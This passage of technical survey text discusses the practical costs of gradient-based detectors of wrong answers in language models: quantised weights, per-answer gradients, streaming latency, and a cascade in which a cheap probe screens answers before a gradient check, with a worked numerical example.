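Many deployed models use quantised weights, which are stored in four or eight bits each instead of sixteen. Training software usually passes error signals through these weights without computing gradients for them. A detector can still use gradients for adapters or hidden states, or compute gradient norms from activations and error signals. Grünefeld and colleagues computed gradient scores on quantised versions of all four models in their question-answering tests. They note that the scale of the gradient depends on how the weights were quantised, so a threshold chosen for one version of a model may not suit another.

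Batching is also difficult because a detector needs a separate gradient for each answer, while standard software computes only the sum over a batch, which is all that training needs. Storing 32 full gradients for the example model would take 448 GB. Running one backward pass per answer avoids storing them all at once but uses the chip inefficiently, as Goodfellow points out. The inner-product method solves the problem for gradient norms, since a single batched pass supplies the activations and error signals for every answer.

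The methods also differ in whether they produce a score in time to stop a wrong answer. Grad Detect and the first version of GRADE need only the question, so they can prevent the model from answering. EPGS, SemGrad, AURORA and the squared gradient norm need a complete answer, so if the user sees each token as the model generates it, the warning comes after the error. The service can hold the answer back until the check finishes, which adds little to the total time but makes the user wait longer for the first word. A probe can run after every token because the activations are already available, but repeating a backward pass for every token would be far too slow.

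### A cheap check before the gradient

A system can use less compute by running a simpler check that needs little compute on every answer and computing gradients only for the suspicious ones. If the simpler check takes c₁ units of compute per answer, the gradient check takes c₂, and a share f of the answers goes on to the gradient check, the average compute per answer is c₁ + f c₂.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a probe flags 80 of the wrong answers and 200 of the right ones. A gradient detector with 75% accuracy on both wrong and right answers then runs on only these 280, which is 72% fewer runs than checking all 1,000. It flags 60 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so more than half of the answers it flags are wrong, compared with a quarter if it checked every answer. But the combination misses 40 wrong answers, while the gradient detector alone would miss 25.

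The example assumes that the gradient detector is as accurate on the flagged answers as on the rest. If the detector tends to make the same mistakes as the probe, it will confirm many of the probe's false alarms, so the second check will add little.

How much time or computation is saved by skipping gradient checks depends on how busy the system is. With the example model on an otherwise idle chip, each check takes 0.07 seconds, so skipping 72% of them saves an average of 0.05 seconds per answer. On a busy server, skipping the same share reduces the added arithmetic from 10.5 trillion to an average of 2.9 trillion operations per answer, which is less than generating the answer required.

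The first check also must not screen out the errors that the gradient check is meant to find. A first check based on confidence, for example, would skip the confident false answers that EPGS is meant to catch. To find them, the gradient check would have to run on the confident answers, which may be most of the model's answers.

A gradient score could also come first, before a step that takes more compute or time, such as sampling many answers or asking a person to review one. Kamat and colleagues propose using their score to decide when a model should look up documents. But like Liew and colleagues and Grünefeld and colleagues, they evaluated their score as a stand-alone detector, so none of these results show how well either arrangement would work.
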